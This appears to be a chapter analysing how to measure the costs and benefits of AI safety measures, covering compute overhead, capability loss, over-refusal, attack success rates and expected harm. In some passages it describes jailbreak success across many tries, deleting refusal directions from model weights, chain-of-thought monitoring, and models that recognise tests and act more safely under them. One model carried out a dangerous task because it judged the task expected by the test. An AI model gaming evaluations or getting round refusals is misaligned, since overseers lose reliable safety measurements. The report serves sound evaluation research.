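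An overhead of 20% means that the same work needs 1.2 times as many chips. If the number of chips is fixed, output falls to 1/1.2 of its previous level, a loss of 17% rather than 20%.

OpenAI has since widened the monitoring without publishing a new percentage. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it also monitors customers' use of the model whenever it uses tools, "with significant compute cost". The August figure covered internal work, so applying it to customers' traffic would be a guess.

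### What the 20% leaves out

The 20% figure excludes the effects of pausing and isolating jobs. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, tested them with attacks and extended the monitoring. When OpenAI published the figure, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra. Engineers also had to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and OpenAI wrote that this had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

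How much delay the pause added depends on the comparator. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, but also that its policy had already committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level. The pause added two weeks compared with continuing development, but it may have added none compared with following the existing policy. The pause also served the monitoring, the isolation and the security tests together, so an analyst who evaluates them separately would overcount the delay by assigning two weeks to each.

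As a rough comparison, if a job consists entirely of monitored inference on a fixed number of chips, losing 17% of its output over a year is equivalent to losing nearly nine weeks' work, more than four times the two-week pause. Reinforcement learning also includes other computation, so its loss would be smaller. The run on hold could change the comparison completely, because nobody outside the company knows its size or when it will start.

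A two-week pause delays a release by two weeks only if the release was waiting on the paused work. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause affected later ones. The value lost to a delay then depends on when the models after the delayed ones are released. If a model normally sells for ten weeks and its successor arrives on the original date, a two-week delay removes a fifth of its selling time. If every later model also slips by two weeks, each keeps its full selling time, but customers get each one two weeks later than they would have. An analyst who can't tell which will happen should report the delay in weeks and show both cases.

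### When the price of a chip is not its cost

The rental price is a good measure of cost only if the developer can get more chips at that price. If every chip is busy, using one for safety takes it away from other work, and the cost is the value of that work. Suppose a company pays $2 for a GPU-hour that would have earned $6 from customers. If it has to turn customers away to run a monitor, each GPU-hour of monitoring costs $6. The same reasoning applies to a hospital bed when the ward is full, because giving it to one patient means another goes without care.

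Leading AI companies appear to be in this position. In the registration statement for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). OpenAI's Altman said in an interview, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

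Gan asks where that compute should come from. A developer can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer to produce stronger models. The paper measures both losses in the same unit, the services that customers go without. Its model is theoretical, and the judgements about risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the results as implications of those judgements, not as estimates of the real danger.

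In the model, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. The developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The chance of losing control of AI during the period is 75%. A regulator tries to reduce that chance without taking away more than 11.5% of the services customers would have received in those 18 months, or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year.

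Extra compute has diminishing returns in all three uses. Halving the research share delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, partly because the developer's stock of chips doubles every six months. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. The value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so cutting the customers' share from 45% to i costs them

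1 − √(i / 45%)

of their services. A cut to 35.2% uses up the 11.5% allowance and raises the safety share to 14.8%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer spends the same allowance mostly at the start, the chance falls to 51%, because early safety knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come and customers lose less while the models are weaker and the chips fewer.

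Starting from that allocation, Gan works out the effects of moving a little more compute to safety. Taking one percentage point from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time, so taking the point from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers. (Hazard, H, is the risk added up over the period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.) But customers wait longer for the better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it ends.

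| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Services lost | Hazard removed | Services lost per unit of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.033 | 12 |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed chips later | 0.66 | 0.041 | 16 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 0.37 | 0.041 | 9 |

The services are in units of Gan's own index, on which customers would receive 31.3 over the 18 months. The last column is the second divided by the third, before rounding. The amount of service lost by using the same chip can vary considerably depending on who would otherwise have used it. Taking compute from customers now loses less service than slowing the research if customers can use the freed chips, and more if they can't. The two losses are equal if customers end up with 63.5% of all compute after the research is finished.

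This answer depends on assumptions that nobody has measured well. If the value of customer services levels off faster than the square root, the compute should come from research even when customers could use every freed chip. If that value levels off more slowly, the compute should come from customers in both cases. Gan also assumes that safety research is very productive, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the danger from 75% to 40%. At a tenth of that productivity, slowing research reduces the hazard less than taking compute from customers does, because the developer spends longer at each dangerous stage and learns little from the extra time.

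The best source of compute for safety also depends on how much the developer already spends on research. If research takes more than 64% of compute, a small cut hardly slows it, and taking compute from research loses less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers received at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Gan takes this as a reason to draw safety's compute from research, but notes that the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research alone could be below 64%.

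At OpenAI, the pause and the monitoring of internal work mainly held back research. Monitoring customers' use of Astra takes chips that could have served customers. A spokesperson said in August that the company would not pass the cost of the internal monitoring on to customers, but they may still have to wait longer for better models because of it.

### Keeping expensive safeguards to the riskiest tasks

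All these costs would be lower if developers could use their most expensive safeguards on only a small part of their work. Ozzie Gooen argues in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that people often dismiss costly safeguards because a company that pays for them will lose to one that doesn't, and that this assumes the company pays on every action. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of a task by k, and the developer uses it on a share p of its computation, then

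blended overhead = p(k − 1).

Gooen's example of a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions gives an overhead of 9.9%. A hundredfold budget could fund many extra checks on each of those actions, or a separate, heavily vetted model designed to be transparent. Gooen concludes that research on very safe but very expensive systems may be worth more than it looks. However, the formula requires the share of computation, not the share of actions. If the riskiest 0.1% of tasks are long and use 2% of the computation, the overhead is 198%.

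The developer also has to recognise the risky tasks. When *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* appeared on LessWrong, one reader asked "Top n% of what?" and pointed out that companies already run classifiers on every prompt. The reply was that those classifiers mainly refuse openly dangerous questions, while the proposal concerns tasks where a mistake would do serious damage, such as work on a company's main database.

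Even with a good classifier, the scheme can have a large overhead, because harmless tasks are so much more common than risky ones. Suppose that 0.1% of tasks are risky, that all tasks are the same length, and that a classifier catches 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It sends 1.09% of tasks to the hundredfold safeguard, and the overhead is 108% instead of 9.9%. Nine-tenths of that overhead comes from harmless tasks, and a tenth of the risky tasks still get no extra protection. To keep the overhead below 20%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 900. Running the classifier on every task adds further overhead.

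Gooen accepts that concentrating safeguards would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect it to be. OpenAI's experience partly supports both sides. Before August 2026, it focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. It then extended monitoring to all such runs for its more capable models, and later to customers' use of Astra with tools, which suggests that it no longer trusted itself to identify the risky work in advance. But only the cheap first stage checks everything, and the expensive investigators still review only what the earlier stages pass on.

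## Counting lost capability and refused requests

A safety intervention that adds almost nothing to the computing bill can still be expensive if it makes the model worse at its work. Researchers usually measure this loss by testing the model twice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

capability loss = score before the intervention − score after it,

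with both scores coming from the same tests of general ability. A negative result means that the model improved.

### What to hold fixed

The difference measures the intervention's effect only if nothing else changed. The wording of a prompt can affect a score, so both versions need the same prompts. They also need the same token budget, because a reasoning model allowed to write 8,000 tokens before answering will usually beat the same model limited to 2,000. Other training is harder to control because developers often add safety training in the same stage as other changes. Sun and colleagues list several other causes of a drop in scores, including the choice of training data, the settings of the training algorithm and the sensitivity of the tests.

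The cleanest way to measure lost capability is to train two models that differ only in the intervention. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. One version's training text included about 1% extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. The extra documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by at most 4 percentage points. Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, even though the models are small by current standards. Because of this expense, most estimates rely on less careful comparisons.

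The early estimates came from models trained with human feedback, such as InstructGPT, which scored lower on some standard tests after the training. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training made small models worse and larger ones better. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave nearly equal average exam scores before and after the training. These results suggested that the tax might disappear as models grew, but the training taught models to be helpful as well as harmless, so the scores don't isolate the effect of safety training. OpenAI also limited InstructGPT's losses by mixing general text into the training, which, as Sun and colleagues point out, takes more computation, so part of the tax was extra computation instead of lost capability.

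### A geometric account of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to explain why safety training costs some capabilities more than others. A language model represents the text it is working on as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in certain other directions makes it better at mathematics, programming and so on. Training can move the point only a limited distance. The tax rate is then

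τ = ‖P_C v‖²,

where v is the safety direction, with length 1, and P_C v is its projection (its shadow) on the subspace formed by the capability directions. A rate of 0 means that safety is at right angles to every capability, so the developer can improve it without affecting them.

For example, suppose the space has two dimensions, safety points along (1, 0) and the only capability points along (−0.6, 0.8). The projection has length 0.6, so the tax rate is 0.36. If training can move the model by one unit, the developer has these options, among others:

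| Direction of training | Safety gain | Capability change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60), which protects capability | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0.94, 0.33), a compromise | 0.94 | −0.30 |
| (1, 0), straight towards safety | 1.00 | −0.60 |

The developer can get 80% of the possible safety gain without losing any capability. Moving from the top row to the middle row loses about 2.1 units of capability per extra unit of safety, and moving from the middle to the bottom loses about 5.3. Someone who compared the bottom row only with the untrained model would calculate a loss of 0.6 per unit and miss how much larger the loss was for the last part of the gain.

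The tax rate does not show whether any capability is lost. If the capability direction were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the rate would still be 0.36, because squaring removes the sign, but training straight towards safety would raise capability by 0.6. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the paper's formula, this is true only when the two directions are opposite, since the rate is also 1 when they are the same and safety and capability rise together.

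Young also distinguishes overlap that shrinks as models grow from overlap that remains at any size. In a space with d dimensions, m unrelated capabilities pointing in random directions add about m/d to the rate. A hundred of them would add 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% in one with 8,192. The overlap that remains comes from related skills. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of the reader as manipulation does. Researchers could test this distinction by measuring the rate for each capability across a family of models of different sizes.

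The paper reports no such test. It also assumes that the changes are small, the safety direction is already known and the inputs are typical, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Results from Sun and colleagues give some indirect support. Their method removes from each safety update the part that would disturb a sample of general abilities. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the average gain over all their tests from 34.0% to 42.7%. That average includes safety tests, so it doesn't show how much capability the method preserved, but it suggests that part of the usual tax is avoidable.

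### Why a benchmark point is a poor unit of cost

Even a carefully measured loss of four points is hard to interpret. An average of seven tests falls by four points if every test falls by four, or if one falls by 28 and the rest stay the same. A company that sells a programming assistant would care a great deal if the 28-point loss were in programming. Young cites evidence that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, so an average over many kinds of task may hide the largest loss.

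The value of a point also depends on the score. A drop from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, while a drop from 50% to 49% increases it by only 2%. If both versions of a model score close to 100%, the test may be too easy to detect a loss that would matter on harder work. Adding up points from several tests may also count one loss twice if the tests draw on the same skill, as two mathematics tests might. Young's formulas show that the combined tax on overlapping capabilities can be smaller than the sum of the separate taxes.

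Refusals cause the double counting that is easiest to avoid. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 harmless questions correctly. After safety training, it refuses 50 questions, including 40 it used to answer correctly, and gets 10 more of the others wrong. Its score falls from 80% to 75% because the test marks refusals as wrong answers. An analyst who reports "five points of capability and 50 refusals" has counted 40 questions twice. It would be better to report 10 new wrong answers and 50 refusals. The analyst could also note that 10 of the refusals replaced wrong answers.

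### Pricing the loss in compute

Leike's approach measures the tax as the extra computation needed to restore the old score, instead of as points lost. The result depends on how the safer model fails. Suppose the original model solves 84% of programming tasks and the safer one solves 60%. If each attempt is independent, two attempts succeed on 1 − 0.4² = 84% of tasks, so the tax is 100%. If automatic tests can detect failed first attempts, only 40% of tasks need a second attempt, and the tax falls to 40%. But if the safer model fails the same tasks every time, more attempts won't restore the score.

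OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) applies a similar idea to a safety property. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and monitorability is how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. The researchers trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about a hundred, then trained them all further on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models with equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra inference compute needed to use the smaller model a *monitorability tax*.

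The post uses the term in two ways. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters scores 70% using 1,000 tokens per answer, and a model with 20 billion parameters needs 8,000 tokens to reach the same score. At two operations per parameter per token, the small model uses 1.6 times as much compute, so the tax is 60%. The company could have used that compute to let the large model write 1,600 tokens, which might have raised its score to 72%. In that case, the tax at equal compute is two points. Both figures measure the effect of the same switch from the large model to the small one, so an analyst should report one or the other but not add them.

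OpenAI's text gives no figure for the extra compute and leaves out the time users spend waiting for longer reasoning. The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between models may be due to chance. The capability scores came from mathematics, science and programming, so the small models might fall further behind on other work.

Compute is a good unit for this kind of loss because the analyst can add it to the other computing costs. It works badly when the intervention has removed knowledge that the model can't work out, or when the model refuses harmless questions, because it will often refuse the same question again on the next try.

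### Measuring refusals

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Most harmless requests carry little risk of refusal, so researchers write harmless test prompts that look dangerous. XSTest includes figures of speech and words with two meanings, such as a question about killing a computer process. OR-Bench covers topics such as violence, privacy and self-harm, and its hard subset contains the prompts closest to the line between safe and unsafe.

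These tests are useful for comparing two filters, but they overstate how often ordinary users meet a refusal. If the model refuses almost nothing except borderline requests,

refusal rate in use = b × r,

where b is the share of harmless requests that are borderline and r is the refusal rate on those. Suppose a model refuses 30% of a borderline test set. If 1% of the public's harmless requests are borderline, it refuses 0.3% of them, a hundredth of the test result. If 40% of a poison-control centre's requests are borderline, it refuses 12%. The developer can estimate b by sampling its own traffic, and should do so separately for groups such as doctors and security researchers, whose work often sounds dangerous. The real r may also be lower than the test result, since the test's authors chose difficult prompts.

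The analyst then has to decide how to value what users lose when a request is refused. The invented fraud filter refuses a million harmless requests a year. If users get answers to half of these by spending 30 seconds rephrasing each one, they lose about 4,200 hours a year. The other half go unanswered, and those answers may be worth much more than the lost time or almost nothing.

### The cost in different languages

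Counting refusals misses answers that safety training has made vaguer or less complete. *Who Pays More for Safety* tried to measure both by comparing four open models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The removal procedure finds a single direction in the model's internal space that is associated with refusal and deletes it from the weights, which relies on much the same assumption as Young's theory. The researchers drew 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset, in English and five other languages. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two answers to each prompt was more helpful, once in each order. The "safety cost" is the rate at which the modified copy's answer wins.

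The table gives this rate for the three languages that appear in all of the study's main checks.

| Language | Average of three models | Qwen3-32B | Small Qwen3 models trained for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.6% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| Chinese | 35.8% | 55.6% | 41.5% |
| Thai | 41.2% | 45.0% | 39.5% |

The average of three models supports the paper's main conclusion, that the alignment tax is higher for users of other languages than for English speakers. Korean had the highest tax, at 44.3%. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order. Each average rests on only 450 comparisons, so the four-point difference between English and Chinese could be due to chance, though the 13-point difference between English and Korean is much less likely to be.

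The Qwen3 results show the opposite pattern, with the highest alignment tax in English. The paper's explanation is that Qwen3's safety training has little effect in the other languages, so the tax there is small but people are also less protected. An analyst who looked only at the tax would wrongly conclude that Qwen3 treats Thai speakers well.

The levels in the table are harder to interpret than the differences between languages. A judge with no preference would give 50%, so a cost of 31.6% means that GPT-5-mini usually preferred the safety-trained model's answer. Safety training may have improved the answers, or deleting the refusal direction may have damaged the copy. The researchers checked that any damage was similar across languages. This supports comparing the languages, but it does not show that the copy is a fair baseline for measuring the size of the tax.

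To avoid this problem, they also trained two small Qwen3 models on 60,000 shared examples, then gave one 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The safety-trained model therefore had less multilingual practice, which should have made it look worse in Chinese and Thai. Yet the measured alignment tax was lower in those languages than in English, so the difference in practice does not explain the result.

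On the hard subset of OR-Bench, differences in cost between languages closely followed differences in refusals, but on the other two test sets, refusals explained little of the variation in cost. When both models answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were. A developer could therefore eliminate refusals on these tests and still give users worse answers.

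### When the lost capability is dangerous

So far, a lower score has always been a cost, but it is harder to classify when the test measures a skill that attackers want. For example, Moonshot announced cuts to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro amid fears that more autonomous AI could increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The cuts lowered the model's hacking score by 9.5 points, which is a capability loss by the definition above but also the safety gain that Moonshot wanted.

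There is a good case for counting the lost capability as a cost, because security teams write exploits to show that a flaw in their own software is serious and to check that a repair works. A company can lift a filter for customers it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but Moonshot's cuts affect everyone who uses its model. The cuts matter most to defenders who need an open model because they can't send their code to an outside company.

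The argument for calling it a gain is that little else protects an open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers found that the previous model, K3, helped with exploits and offensive operations without resistance. Even if Moonshot had added stronger refusals to K3.1 Pro, users could have removed them with the method used in *Who Pays More for Safety*. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, though someone with enough data and computing power could train it back in.

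Both descriptions are right, and which matters more depends on who uses the skill. Suppose one exploit task in 20 is malicious and the cuts make the same share of malicious and legitimate tasks fail. The cuts are then worthwhile if stopping one malicious task prevents more than 19 times the harm that one failed legitimate task causes. That seems likely if the targets include hospitals and power grids, and less likely if most attackers would switch to another model. Defenders can switch too, which reduces the harm from failed legitimate tasks.

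An analyst can't use the 9.5 points as both the cost and the effect, because the ratio would be exactly 1 for any intervention, good or bad. The effect might instead be the share of attacks that succeed against a realistic target, and the cost might be the lost ability to find and repair flaws, plus any loss in ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the new model scored 61.2% on the company's test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. But K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3, so the higher score doesn't show that the cuts did no harm to programming ability. Checking that would require comparing the released model with the version trained without the cuts, on the same programming test.

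## Measuring the safety gain

The denominator of an ICER is the extra effect, which for a safety intervention should be the harm it avoids. Nobody can count frauds and attacks that never happened, so researchers measure something easier. The four measures below are common choices.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed | How many real attackers there are, and how much damage the output could do |
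| Harmful score | Average rating of the answers, for instance from 1 (harmless) to 5 | Whether a few answers are very dangerous or many are slightly so |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand expert attempts | Weaknesses that skilled testers find | Attackers with more time than the testers, or different skills |
| Hours to first success | Working time before a tester first gets through | What happens next, when others can copy the method |

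Skilled testers come closest to a real attack, so hours to first success and vulnerability counts, such as those Anthropic has published for its Constitutional Classifiers, can be more informative than automated tests. These measures are also expensive to collect, and hours to first success has no exact value if nobody succeeds. Fable 5's testers found no universal jailbreak, so an analyst can say only that the figure was above 1,000 hours. A harmful score is an average, so it doesn't show the spread of the ratings. If half of a model's answers rate 1 and half rate 5, its score is 3, the same as if every answer rated 3, but the 5s are much more useful to a criminal.

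### What an attack success rate depends on

Most papers report attack success rates, which depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The method with the higher rate had 392 tries at each request, and the other had one. With 392 tries, even a method that succeeds on 1% of tries would succeed on 98% of requests.

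The size of the safety gain also depends on the number of tries. Suppose an intervention cuts the chance of success on each try from 10% to 1%.

| Tries per request | Success before | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39.5% | 60 points |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

The intervention and its cost are the same in each row, but the cost per point is more than 80 times as high in the last row as in the middle one. The analyst should use the number of tries a real attacker would make. This number may be in the thousands if the attacker can automate the tries, or only a few if the company closes accounts after repeated attempts.

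The measured safety gain also depends on the choice of test requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the set's political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. An intervention that makes a model refuse such questions will appear to improve safety, when the refusals should count toward the alignment tax.

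An average can also hide large differences between attacks. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested a rule that stops an answer if the model has not begun to lean towards refusal within five tokens. Across four models and three kinds of attack, the rule cut the average attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It had no effect on one kind of attack on any model, but it cut the success rate of another kind from 80% to zero on one model. The average would be quite different if attackers preferred one method, so the analyst should weight each kind of attack by how often people are likely to use it.

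### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

The 39.6% came from an automatic judge, a model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Park and colleagues ran two other judges on the same 720 answers, and attack success was 33.3% with one and 42.9% with the other. They also labelled 240 answers themselves, including many on which the judges disagreed, and found 108 of them ambiguous or only partly harmful. On the 132 clear cases, the three judges matched the human label 102, 88 and 103 times. These answers were harder to label than typical ones, so the judges' usual error rates are probably lower.

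A judge's errors change the measured gain in a predictable way. If the true success rate is α, and the judge correctly flags a share t of successful attacks but wrongly flags a share f of failed ones, then

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α).

With t at 90% and f at 30%, a true fall of 20 points is measured as a fall of 12, so the intervention's measured cost per point is two-thirds higher than its true cost per point. If t and f are the same for every option, the options' ranking does not change.

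The more serious problem is that an intervention may change how the model writes, which can change the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it reports a rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistake. An intervention that had the same effect on the judge could appear to improve safety by 14 points when safety had not changed. To check for this, people should label a separate sample of answers from each option.

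Some judges decline to rate certain answers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that their judge declined to rate 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second judge classed 167 of those 240 as successful attacks. Counting the unrated answers as failed attacks would have made most of the defences look 7 to 9 points safer.

### Surrogate outcomes

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate is, in medical terms, a surrogate outcome, a result that stands in for the one people care about. Doctors use surrogates because deaths and strokes can take years to count, while a drug's effect on blood pressure shows within weeks.

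A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed these heartbeats, which were associated with a higher risk of sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 755 patients whose heartbeats had improved on flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, then received that drug, and 743 others received a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

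NICE therefore distinguishes three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible biological reason why the surrogate should affect the final outcome. Better evidence comes from observational studies in which patients with better surrogate results also live longer or stay healthier. The strongest comes from randomised trials in which treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome to a corresponding degree. Flecainide had a plausible mechanism and observational support, but failed when researchers tested it in a randomised trial.

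For most AI safety tests, the only evidence that better scores mean less harm is a plausible mechanism. To get observational evidence, researchers would need to compare test scores with actual misuse across many models, and developers rarely publish enough data on misuse. A company could run a trial for a common harm such as fraud by applying a safety filter to a random half of its accounts and counting confirmed frauds in each half. No trial could be large enough to measure a filter's effect on the risk of a rare catastrophe.

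### When a better score does not mean a safer model

Researchers can at least check whether an improvement on one test carries over to another. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, using a small reasoning model and two safety-trained versions of it, SafePATH and STAR-1. They tested the models on requests that stated a harmful aim directly and on others where the model had to infer it.

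| Model | Unsafe answers, aim stated | Unsafe answers, aim inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

An analyst who used only direct requests would conclude that STAR-1 dominates SafePATH, since it is equally safe and refuses fewer harmless prompts. When the model has to infer the aim, SafePATH prevents 27 more unsafe answers per hundred than STAR-1, but it also refuses about five more harmless prompts per hundred. Most buyers worried about such requests would probably choose SafePATH, so changing the surrogate reverses the decision. The model's settings also matter. Fu and colleagues found that another model, GPT-oss-20b, answered safely in 7% of the inferred cases when it reasoned briefly and in 76% when it reasoned at length.

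A safety score may also rise because the model has become more capable. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests rose with models' general capability. They called the resulting risk *safetywashing*, in which a developer presents capability progress as safety progress. An analyst who used such a test would find that each new model had a negative alignment tax, even if nobody had worked on its safety. Comparing versions of the same model with and without the intervention avoids most of this error. *EvalSafetyGap*, which draws on 373 studies, describes a broader form of the problem, in which developers improve a score by training or selecting models for it while the property it is meant to measure remains uncertain.

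More recent work has examined models that recognise a test and may behave better because of it. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. On dangerous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a fifth of episodes, the measured unsafe rate would be 36%, compared with 39% in ordinary use. This error is small, but safety training could enlarge it. If training made the model suspicious in three-fifths of episodes, the measured rate would fall to 30%, and the analyst would record a six-point gain even though the rate in ordinary use was still 39%.

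Whether suspicion has this effect is still unclear. *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes, though in one episode the model wrote that it was probably expected to carry out the dangerous task as part of the test, and did so. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signs of test recognition changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. An analyst can report how often the model mentions a test under each option, but this will miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

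### From a test score to expected harm

To turn a success rate into harm, an analyst needs several more numbers:

expected harm = uses × share of malicious attempts × chance of success × chance that success leads to harm × severity.

The invented fraud filter checks 90 million requests a year. If one request in 9,000 is an attempt at fraud, there are 10,000 attempts a year. The filter cuts the share that succeed from 43% to 3%. One successful attempt in ten leads to a completed fraud, and the average victim loses £2,000. With these inputs, the filter costs £200,000 in its first year and prevents the same 400 frauds as before, which would have caused £800,000 of losses.

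The next table changes one link at a time by a factor of ten.

| Change | Frauds prevented | Cost per fraud prevented | Cost per £1 of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | £500 | 25p |
| One request in 900 is malicious | 4,000 | £50 | 2.5p |
| One request in 90,000 is malicious | 40 | £5,000 | £2.50 |
| One success in 100 leads to a fraud | 40 | £5,000 | £2.50 |
| The average victim loses £200 | 400 | £500 | £2.50 |
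| 9 million uses a year | 40 | £3,200 | £1.60 |
| 30% of attempts succeed with the filter | 130 | £1,540 | 77p |
| 0.3% of attempts succeed with the filter | 427 | £470 | 23p |

A tenfold change in the share of malicious requests, or in the chance that success leads to harm, changes the cost per fraud tenfold. The number of uses has a smaller effect because the filter costs less to run when there are fewer requests to check. Safety tests measure the values in the last two rows. If the filter lets through ten times as much, the cost per fraud triples. If it lets through a tenth as much, the cost falls by only 6%, because it already stopped nearly everything. In this example, a better estimate of how many users are fraudsters would be more useful than a more precise jailbreak test.

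The other links matter less when an analyst only wants to rank filters. If two filters face the same attackers, and one costs half as much per point of reduction in attack success, it also costs half as much per fraud prevented. This doesn't hold if the filters stop different people. A filter that blocks only clumsy requests may stop many attempts by people who could never have carried out the fraud, while letting competent attackers through.

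### Why harm is not proportional to attack success

The chain treats each attempt as separate, but attackers share what works. For example, 1,000 people might be looking for a way past a filter, and any of them who found one would post it online.

| Chance that each person finds a method | Chance that everyone gets one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% |
| 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |

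Halving the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% prevents almost no harm here, while cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% prevents most of the harm, even though the drop is much smaller in percentage points. Assigning the same value to every percentage point would misjudge both changes. When attackers share a method online, the developer can also find it and block it, so the harm depends on how long the method keeps working and how many people use it in that time. A company that blocks shared methods within a day instead of a month may prevent more harm than one that halves its attack success rate.

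Some harms, by contrast, require several successes. If an attacker needs five separate pieces of help and has a 50% chance of getting each, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. Halving each probability cuts this to about 0.1%, a 32-fold reduction. The reduction is smaller if the attacker can retry the pieces that fail.

### Published estimates of the links

Several groups have tried to estimate such chains with real data and expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It calculates the chance of success from the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into a network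 and then running harmful software there. Experts estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular test problems. A computer then draws many values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the procedure, which borrows from risk assessment in the nuclear industry.

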